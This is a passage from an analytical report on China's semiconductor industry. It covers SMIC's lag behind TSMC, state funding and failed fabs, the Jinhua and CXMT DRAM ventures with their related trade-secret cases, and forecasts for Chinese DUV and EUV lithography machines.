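| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| First 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 (mining chip), 2023 (phone processor) | 3 to 5 years |
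| Density of TSMC's N6 | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |

These are dates of first production and don't measure cost or volume, where SMIC is probably further behind. The last row also understates SMIC's lag, because TSMC introduced its much denser 5 nm process in the same year as N6. By late 2026, more than six years later, SMIC had still not matched that density. These measurements are hard to reconcile with the claim of an industry figure quoted by Ma that the gap with the frontier was "no longer wide".

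### State money and failed factories

China's main source of public money for chips is the National Integrated Circuits Industry Development Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry*, the state set it up in 2014 with $21 billion and added more than $35 billion in 2019. About 70 per cent of the first $39 billion it invested went into manufacturing. Local governments announced more than 15 funds of their own, worth $25 billion. In 2024 the central government launched a third round of the Big Fund, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.

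SMIC needed this kind of outside money because a chip factory has to buy most of its machines before it can sell anything. In its 2009 report, SMIC warned that its operating income would not cover its planned investment. The same money also attracted companies with little chance of making a chip. Hongxin, a start-up in Wuhan, advertised plans to raise $20 billion and hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former senior research executive at TSMC, to lead it. He left within a year, before production began, as the company ran out of cash, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020). The public radio station WAMC counted Hongxin among six multibillion-dollar chip projects that failed within two years.

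Hongxin had hired someone at least as senior as Liang, but the new hire's experience was of little use because the company had no established factory or research team and the promised money did not arrive.

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, abandoned a factory in Chengdu in 2018, and it stood empty for five years until Huali announced that it would take it over. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions* calls this a rare recovery among projects that have cost tens of billions of dollars. Corruption added to the losses, and in 2022 Chinese investigators detained several people connected with the Big Fund, including Ding Wenwu, its president at the time.

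Critics can fairly say that China spent an enormous amount of money and is still five years behind. It is harder to say how much of that money was wasted. A government that wants several firms to try a difficult technology should expect some to fail, but Hongxin's failure was not of that kind, because the company failed before it reached the difficult work.

### A moving frontier

Acquisition has not brought China's chipmakers level with the leaders so far, but the gap has narrowed. The factory in Shanghai was 10 to 15 years behind in the mid-1980s, and Project 908 began production with a process about ten years old. SMIC was about four years behind TSMC at both 28 nm and 14 nm, so it was improving at about the same rate. VerWey puts SMIC only one or two years behind the leaders, which may have been true of some of its earlier processes but does not fit those two.

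Other chipmakers with better access to technology also failed to keep up with TSMC. UMC of Taiwan stopped at 14 nm. GlobalFoundries licensed its 14 nm process from Samsung and could buy any machine on the market, but it gave up leading-edge development in 2018 because its expected sales did not justify the expense. SMIC continued, with much poorer access, because the Chinese government wanted a domestic supplier and was willing to pay for one. Since nearly everyone else also failed to catch TSMC, SMIC's failure is weak evidence that acquired know-how was useless.

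The reasons for the lag seem to have changed. At 28 nm and 14 nm SMIC could still buy most of the equipment it needed, so its four-year delay probably came mainly from slower learning and fewer resources. Below 7 nm the machines matter more. Liang wrote in 2020 that work on the hardest parts of 5 nm and 3 nm had begun, but that full development could start only when an EUV machine arrived, and none ever did. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could eventually match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV, though each further step would cost more and leave less room for error.

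Samsung had hired Liang six years before SMIC did. Unlike SMIC, it could buy EUV machines, and it began 3 nm production in 2022. But Samsung was also far richer than SMIC and had been making advanced chips for decades, so the machines account for only part of the difference.

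## Memory chips: Fujian Jinhua and CXMT

Fujian Jinhua, in the city of Jinjiang, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in Hefei, both started in 2016 with local government money and know-how from abroad. They set out to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. A DRAM chip stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, with a transistor to control access to it, and repeats that cell billions of times. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated the business at the time. Of the two Chinese companies, only CXMT could go on buying foreign machines. By late 2026 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and Jinhua still lacked the equipment for full production at its first factory.

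### Jinhua, UMC and Micron's files

Jinhua had money but no DRAM technology. It agreed to pay UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop a DRAM process that both companies would own and Jinhua would use for mass production. UMC made processors and other logic chips to its customers' designs and had no DRAM business, so it hired people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Stephen Chen, the subsidiary's president until July 2015, negotiated the agreement for UMC, led the project and later became president of Jinhua. He recruited J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang from the subsidiary.

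American prosecutors charged both companies and all three men in September 2018. They alleged in the indictment that Wang had downloaded more than 900 confidential Micron files before he left (U.S. Department of Justice, *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, And Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*, 2018).

UMC admitted part of this in October 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* sets out the agreed facts. Ho and Wang brought Micron's information with them, and UMC's IT department found some of it on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so that staff could keep using the files unnoticed. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which specify limits such as how close together two wires can safely be. A manufacturer learns these limits partly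 by ruining wafers, so another company's rules can save much testing. UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret and paid a $60 million fine (UMC, 2020). Prosecutors dropped the conspiracy and espionage charges against it.

After a non-jury trial in San Francisco, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of every charge on 27 February 2024. GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* cites the court's electronic records for the verdict. The written order is one page long and gives no reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg reprint, reports that she found prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. Chen, Ho and Wang never appeared in court, so there is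 no American verdict on them. Micron and Jinhua had settled their own dispute in December 2023.

UMC's guilty plea and Jinhua's acquittal are compatible. UMC admitted what its employees did with Micron's files in Taiwan, while the case against Jinhua depended on proving that Jinhua itself took part.

### The export ban of October 2018

By the time of the acquittal, Jinhua had been under an American export ban for more than five years. The ban took effect on 30 October 2018, before any court had considered the evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence for everything covered by American export rules and told officials to refuse applications by default. The stated reason was partly commercial. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) that Jinhua's output,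 probably based on American technology, would threaten the American companies that supplied memory for military systems.

Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that Jinhua had spent $6 billion, hired about 1,000 people and set up a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month. Its deadline for starting full production, at about 60,000 wafers a month, was only months away. Engineers from the toolmakers ASML and KLA were on the factory floor, advising Jinhua's staff on how to use the machines. Staff from Applied Materials, another toolmaker, left the day the United States announced the ban. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning work on a second assembly line. On 31 October UMC suspended its research for Jinhua.

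Jinhua therefore lost its main source of know-how at almost the same time as its tool suppliers, so it is hard to say how much damage the loss of tools did by itself. The machines already installed were less useful without the engineers who knew how to tune them. Jinhua might well have struggled anyway. A pilot line does not show that a company can make DRAM at a competitive cost, and UMC had never made DRAM either.

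TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported in January 2026 that Jinhua was making small quantities of an older kind of stacked memory, mostly for testing and niche uses. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* cites a forecast by Citrini Research that Jinhua would receive equipment for 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Jinhua had been about to reach that capacity in 2018. Citrini also says that the Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with Jinhua.

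### What CXMT got from Qimonda

CXMT's technology came largely from Qimonda, a German company that had been Europe's leading DRAM maker until it went bankrupt in January 2009. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT's leaders once claimed to have obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

The most valuable part was a cell design called the buried wordline. A wordline is the wire that switches on a row of cells. Qimonda sank it into a trench in the silicon instead of running it across the surface, as other designs did. This reduced the area of each cell from 8*F*² to 6*F*², where *F* is the size of the smallest feature the factory can make. At Qimonda's feature size of 46 nm, the area falls from about 16,900 to 12,700 square nanometres, so a third more cells fit on the same piece of silicon. The trench also lengthens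 the path through the transistor, which reduces leakage and helps the cell hold its charge. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all use this arrangement today, so CXMT could keep shrinking the design it had acquired instead of replacing it.

Separately, in December 2019, CXMT licensed a large set of DRAM patents from Polaris, a subsidiary of the Canadian patent company WiLAN. Polaris had bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015 for roughly €30 million. CXMT had announced the start of production three months before the licence, so the licence probably gave it legal protection more than new knowledge.

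CXMT also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies, Siemens and Infineon, and had run early development of the type of capacitor CXMT uses. He could advise on which of Qimonda's choices to keep and how to get a laboratory cell into volume production. Ping Er-xuan, who became a vice-president, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials. Wang and colleagues think people like these mattered more than the documents in taking CXMT from 46 nm to the 10 nm class. They are probably right, since files from a company that closed in 2009 could not describe later generations of DRAM.

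### The Samsung convictions

South Korean courts have found that some newer know-how reached CXMT illegally. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager named Kim to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won for leaking technology to CXMT. DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* reports that the leak concerned 18 nm DRAM. Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) reports that an appeal court upheld the fine that July but cut the prison term to six years, partly because Kim had cooperated with prosecutors.

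On 22 April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former Samsung researcher, surnamed Jeon, to seven years in prison. MDToday's *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* says Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing the leaked 10 nm-class process. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* says the material covered more than 600 manufacturing steps and puts the price at $2 million. Jeon was one of ten people indicted in 2025, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). His conviction does not prove the charges against the other nine.

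A list of 600 steps would greatly help a factory whose engineers could already understand it, as CXMT's could. The verdicts do not show how much time it saved. As at SMIC, the recipe alone would not have been enough to achieve a high yield. Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's yield on its main process is still below the 85 to 90 per cent that is normal for a mature process of that generation. This is an educated guess based on the company's low profit margins in 2024 and 2025.

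### Record sales in a shortage

CXMT's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times the figure a year earlier. Its chief executive credited higher output, better yields and rising prices, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Prices were by far the largest factor, because AI data centres had created a worldwide shortage. The market researcher Counterpoint estimated that total DRAM revenue rose 369 per cent in a year to about $200 billion, while the quantity shipped in the quarter rose by only about 4 per cent, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), in *China's CXMT takes 9% of DRAM market in third quarter*.

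| Company | Share of DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% |
| SK Hynix | 29% |
| Micron | 21% |
| CXMT | 9% |

CXMT's share was up from 5 per cent a year earlier but down from 10 per cent in the second quarter.

The company's gross margin of 89.5 per cent is weak evidence of whether it can match the leaders on cost, because cost differences barely affect margins when prices are far above costs. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30 per cent more than the leaders to make each bit of DDR5, the current standard memory for computers. Suppose a leader's cost is $1.00 and CXMT's is $1.30. At a price of $1.20, the leader earns a margin of 17 per cent and CXMT loses money. At $10, their margins are 90 and 87 per cent. CXMT's gross margin was minus 113 per cent in 2023, before the shortage.

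Factory size is also misleading. Citrini expects CXMT to end 2026 with capacity for 350,000 wafers a month, against 375,000 for Micron, but CXMT has less than half of Micron's revenue. Micron sells more of the expensive kinds of memory and gets more bits from each wafer.

CEIAS puts CXMT three to four years behind the leaders technologically. DRAM makers label their recent generations, from oldest to newest, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Most of CXMT's output in 2026 is equivalent to 1z, while the leaders' newest is 1c. CXMT's products can look more advanced than its manufacturing process. In September 2026 it announced mass production of LPDDR6, the latest standard for phone memory, which debuted in a Xiaomi phone, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026).

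### High-bandwidth memory

The gap matters most in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which AI chips need. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips with thousands of vertical connections between them, and it sits beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Since December 2024 the United States has allowed the three leading makers to sell only older versions to China.

According to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*, CXMT has reportedly sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were by then preparing to mass-produce HBM4, which is two generations ahead. As of 25 November 2026, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Downing (2026) adds in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei sells AI hardware with its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer.

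Stacking multiplies the usual problems with yield, because one cracked chip or bad joint can ruin a whole stack. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield for an eight-layer HBM3 stack in two parts, 35 per cent for making the chips and 70 per cent for stacking and packaging them:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

If every layer were equally likely to fail, a stacking yield of 70 per cent for an eight-layer stack would mean that each layer succeeded about 95.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, a twelve-layer stack would have a stacking yield of only 59 per cent. The inputs are estimates, and CXMT has not published its own figures.

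CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. The same analysts estimate that at the end of 2025 the company was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. The prospectus for its share listing did not mention HBM at all. The government may want CXMT to make much more HBM than would be most profitable.

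### Why memory may be easier to follow

DRAM chips follow specifications published by the industry body JEDEC, so a phone maker can replace one supplier's chip with another's without rewriting its software. CXMT therefore knew exactly what its chips had to do, much as Huawei did with mobile standards. A company with a new AI processor, by contrast, also has to persuade programmers to adapt their software to it.

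A memory factory makes a few designs in large numbers, so its engineers see the same faults repeatedly, whereas a contract manufacturer like SMIC has to make many customers' designs work. A memory chip can also work despite some defects, because it consists mostly of identical cells and designers include spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones. A processor has fewer parts that a spare can replace.

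DRAM makers also needed EUV later than makers of advanced processors did. Micron produced its 1a generation without it, so CXMT has a precedent for advancing at least one more generation without EUV. After that, it will face the same rising cost of extra printing steps as SMIC.

These are good reasons to expect faster progress in memory, but the evidence is mixed. CEIAS's estimate of CXMT's lag is hardly shorter than its estimate of three to five years for Chinese processor manufacturing. CXMT seems to have learned faster, since it reached that position within ten years of its founding, while SMIC has been operating since 2000. But CXMT also started later, when China had more experienced engineers and suppliers.

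Memory is at least as hard a business to survive in. Customers who can switch suppliers freely will do so over small price differences, and in a slump a high-cost producer loses money on every chip. This helped put Qimonda out of business, and falling memory prices had earlier hurt Huahong's venture with NEC. Hefei's government funds put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for CXMT's first phase and stayed invested through nearly a decade of losses. The city also brought in suppliers, including two packaging and testing companies next to the factory. At the end of 2025 CXMT still had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan, but its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost three times that.

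### When a firm loses its tools

In November 2018 analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and CXMT to be forced out of the market. The American government did not extend its ban on Jinhua to CXMT, which kept buying foreign machines while it built its first factory and learned to run it. American rules have limited its access to tools for advanced DRAM since October 2022, but CXMT was already in production by then.

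The two companies also differed in know-how. CXMT had a proven cell design and someone who had helped develop it, while Jinhua relied on a partner that was new to DRAM. Better know-how might have put CXMT ahead even without the ban. But CXMT still needed machines to reach volume production, and Jinhua had money, trained staff and a working pilot line when its expansion stopped.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), of Wuhan, shows that the timing of a ban also matters. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. It started with technology licensed from the American company Spansion and added its own design, Xtacking, in which the memory cells and their control circuits are made on separate wafers, each with the process that suits it best, and then bonded together. In October 2022 Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began withdrawing their staff from YMTC too, according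 to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. The United States blacklisted the company that December. YMTC nevertheless had 13 per cent of world flash shipments by the third quarter of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Unlike Jinhua, it already had a factory in volume production and engineers who could run it without help.

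CXMT is now in a similar position, but it still depends on foreign immersion DUV machines to expand. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict sales of these machines to certain Chinese companies. Citrini expects Chinese lithography machines to make up for any lost imports by 2028, while Tom's Hardware doubts they will produce much DRAM before the early 2030s.

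## Lithography machines: rebuilding ASML's tools

SMIC and CXMT print their most advanced chips on machines from ASML, a Dutch company that makes nearly all the world's immersion DUV machines and every commercial EUV machine. Chinese engineers have taken ASML's older machines apart, and Chinese recruiters have hired people who worked on its newest ones. In 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began building immersion DUV machines in small numbers. There is no public evidence yet of a Chinese machine printing advanced chips for sale.

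### How the machines print a pattern

A lithography machine works like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the picture. A plate called a mask carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. In an immersion DUV machine, a laser shines light with a wavelength of 193 nm through the mask. Lenses reduce the image to a quarter of its size and focus it on a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The machine exposes one small rectangle, moves the wafer and exposes the next. A fluid then washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats this with a new mask for each layer.

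The wavelength and the lens limit how fine the pattern can be:

Narrowest line = *k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*

Here *k* depends on how well the factory runs the process, and 0.28 is close to the practical limit. *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. With air below the lens, *NA* reaches about 0.93, which gives lines 58 nm wide. An immersion machine replaces the air with a thin layer of water. Steeply angled light that would reflect back at the air can pass into the water, which raises *NA* to 1.35 and reduces the narrowest line to 40 nm. A 28 nm process, despite its name, needs lines about 45 nm wide, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. SMIC's 7 nm process has finer patterns, which it has to print in several passes.

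EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm. At the 0.33 *NA* of a standard EUV machine, the same formula gives lines about 11 nm wide. But this light is very hard to make and use. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a powerful laser strikes 50,000 tiny droplets of tin every second, and the resulting plasma gives off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine needs a vacuum inside and mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light, and the losses multiply. After ten mirrors, the fraction left is:

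0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

With only about 3 per cent of the light reaching the wafer, a weak source would make every exposure very slow.

Chipmakers also care about throughput (the number of wafers a machine prints per hour) and overlay (how accurately it lines up each pattern with the ones below). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts ASML's best immersion machines at 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. Overlay matters even more at 7 nm, where several passes have to line up within a single layer.

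### Why drawings are not enough

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Competitors cannot buy EUV components from some of the most important suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes EUV optics in a subsidiary that supplies them only to ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of it. ASML bought Cymer, its light-source maker, in 2013. ASML's contracts also forbid core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else.

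Complete drawings would not replace these companies. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optical system for ASML's newest EUV model has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce. Developing it took more than 10 million working hours, or roughly 6,000 person-years. A drawing can specify a mirror's shape to a fraction of a nanometre, but a factory still has to polish the mirror that accurately and measure the result.

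The knowledge is also spread among many people. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that those who worked on the light source mostly did not know how the optics worked. A competitor could therefore hire the entire light-source team and still be unable to make a mirror.

Even a finished machine needs years of tuning in customers' factories. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. During those years, chipmakers ran test wafers, ASML fixed the faults they found, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going. When a wafer fails, engineers from both sides have to work out whether the lithography machine or another step caused the fault. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge about one machine in one production line. A new DUV machine, which uses older technology, also typically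 takes at least a year of repeated adjustment before it is stable enough for production, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

### What Chinese engineers have acquired

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. Chipmakers wanted them for production, but industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies also often buy foreign tools just to study how the parts fit together. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a team of about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble lithography components. A camera films each desk, and workers earn a bonus for each successful reassembly.

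Buyers have also found parts on the second-hand market, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final customer. Banks auction old chipmaking equipment, and Chinese auctions were still selling older ASML machines in October 2025. These purchases let engineers test a complete system before Chinese suppliers can make every part of it.

Hackers from China have broken into ASML more than once, according to the AI Futures Project, and a former employee took confidential information to China. ASML said the employee's theft was unlikely to be material to its business. In a separate case, ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a Chinese former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. Reuters reports that the defendant filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support. None of these accounts identifies a Chinese machine developed with any of this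 information.

In 2019 China began a drive to hire chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) each, according to Reuters. It recruited Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose team in Shanghai then filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Other recruits went to a secret project in Shenzhen. One veteran ASML engineer was given an identity card in a false name on arrival there, and recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

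### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen team finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. In December 2025, Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the project, that the machine could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that the machine had still not exposed a wafer.

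ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the team had no complete one to copy and depended heavily on what its recruits remembered. Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering the technology would have been nearly impossible without those recruits. The team enlarged its crude prototype to get more power, so it fills most of a factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype uses parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

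The prototype's main weakness is its optics. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got EUV light into its optical system but could not match Zeiss's precision. This fits the rest of the evidence about recruitment, since engineers recruited from ASML could explain how to use Zeiss's mirrors but probably not how to make them.

Other Chinese groups are working on the light source. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Lin's group uses a different kind of laser and converts 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5 per cent. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented a 15-watt source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company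 claims 90 per cent domestic content and is three to five years from mass production. If the 15-watt figure and ASML's 600 watts are measured the same way, each exposure would take about 40 times as long as on ASML's machines.

Korean specialists interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results and can attract more money by publicising prototypes. That is a good reason to discount Langdao Silex's announcement, but it applies less to the Shenzhen prototype, which the government kept secret. Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged that month that China still relied on DUV while it developed EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical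 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

### From SMEE to Aishengna

China has been working on DUV machines for much longer. The government backed the founding of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) in 2002 to develop a domestic one. SMEE sold about $50 million worth of an early type in the 2010s, then dropped it for lack of interest. It built a 90 nm prototype in 2011. The AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales of that machine since, but Tom's Hardware says it was in mass production by May 2025. Buyers were wary. One Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia about a customer whose SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year. SMEE did better with less demanding machines for packaging finished chips.

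Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with close ties to Huawei, started in 2022 and seems to have moved faster. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine by September 2025, and the Financial Times compared it to an ASML model from 2008.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun making immersion machines (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital, and it has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The day before the Reuters report, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that an unnamed company planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to *China's chip tool push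 shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling).

Aishengna has no website and has not confirmed any of this. Reuters expected deliveries during 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says the first five machines had already shipped for 28 nm tests. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Korean experts expected early yields of only 10 to 20 per cent and two to three years of tests, according to ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026). Nobody has published the machine's throughput or overlay, which would best show how good it is.

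A Financial Times report in September gave a higher number. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) summarises it and names Yuliangsheng as the maker. Because Aishengna had absorbed staff from Yuliangsheng, the two reports may describe many of the same machines. Chipmakers were trying the machines on simpler chips while engineers refined the design, but SMIC still depended on ASML for production.

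Some of the prototypes also use foreign lenses and light sources. Sources told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss lenses, but Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. That market could reasonably supply a dozen machines, but not hundreds. Huawei is investing in Chinese suppliers of lenses and lasers to close the gap. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein compared Huawei's role to project management. Thousands of suppliers and customers have to work together on such a machine, and Huawei has the money and influence to organise them.

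### A forecast based on ASML's history

The AI Futures Project's forecast concerns commercial chip production on a large scale, which is a much higher bar than a working machine. It asks when Chinese immersion machines will do this at 7 nm, and when Chinese EUV machines will do it at 5 nm or below. It reaches each date in two ways, both using the same sum:

Forecast = Chinese starting date + years that ASML or the wider industry took from a comparable point

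The industry method takes the year China's industry began work on a technology and adds the time the world's industry took to develop it. For DUV, that was 30 years, from the first research machine in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The count can also start from SMEE's first sale of an early DUV machine in 2011. ASML reached the equivalent point in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, which gives 2038 for China. For EUV, the industry took 23 years, from an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China may have started seriously in 2015, when the government made EUV a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan, or in 2021, when Huawei took a central role. Those starting years would give 2038 and 2044.

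The product method instead matches a Chinese prototype to an ASML machine. According to the forecast, Yuliangsheng's 2025 machine was about as good as ASML's in 2007. From there, ASML took eight years to offer a model capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 years to use immersion machines for commercial 7 nm production. The Shenzhen EUV prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm production.

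| Chinese machines in large-scale commercial use | Industry method | Product method |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm or below | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The forecast therefore starts from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, to be adjusted for differences between China and ASML. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rest mainly on ASML's experience. Part of ASML's delay before 2018 also came from a lack of demand rather than from lithography, since nobody was trying to sell 7 nm chips in 2009, whereas China's chipmakers already want machines that can make them.

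China also knows which approach works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it switched to tin, so China can skip that experiment. Recruits and second-hand parts also save time, and the government can pay for work that a private supplier would consider too risky. According to the forecast, AI systems could speed up the software and simulations, though engineers would still have to carry out physical experiments.

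But ASML had better partners. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf led their fields before EUV work began, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. TSMC, Samsung and Intel were better placed to find a machine's faults than SMIC is today. Export controls on other advanced tools also make it hard for China to set up a 5 nm production line for testing an EUV machine. Chinese companies make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist their country uses for DUV, and have barely started on EUV photoresist.

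For DUV, the reasons to expect faster progress seem stronger, because Chinese engineers have many complete machines to study and customers who may soon have no alternative. The early 2030s look more likely than the late 2030s. For EUV, the weak optics and the lack of a good test line probably offset much of the benefit of knowing ASML's solution in advance.

### What the July news changed

The July reports are evidence against the view that China would need until the 2030s to build any usable immersion machine. They do not refute the forecast, which already accounted for Yuliangsheng's prototype and the company's hope of mass production as early as 2027. Delivering a few machines for 28 nm tests is still far short of large-scale 7 nm production.

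Suppose Aishengna's 2026 machine is as good as the ASML model that the Financial Times compared it with. The AI Futures Project dates that model to 2009, and using 2009 and 2026 in the product method moves the DUV range from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035. If the model dates from 2008, as Tom's Hardware reports, the range does not change. Published throughput and overlay figures from a production line, or orders from SMIC for dozens of machines, would be a much better reason to bring the forecast forward.

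Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS were more optimistic about DUV in September. They thought China could reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, but was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The gap between the UBS and AI Futures Project estimates for DUV is smaller than it looks, since China could make many immersion machines for 28 nm chips years before it used them profitably at 7 nm. Their EUV estimates roughly agree. The target of 2028 or 2030 in Shenzhen is for a working chip, which could come many years before commercial production.

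UBS compared China's current position to ASML's in 2004. ASML shipped its first immersion machine that year and began mass-producing EUV machines about 15 years later. A similar wait would take China to about 2041, which fits UBS's doubts about EUV.

### Did export controls slow China or help its toolmakers?

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2019 it stopped the first planned delivery, to SMIC. Later rules also covered ASML's best immersion machines. Some Chinese factories can still get an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. The proposed MATCH Act would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the machines they already own. According to Tom's Hardware, a service ban would directly affect production of every advanced chip China makes.

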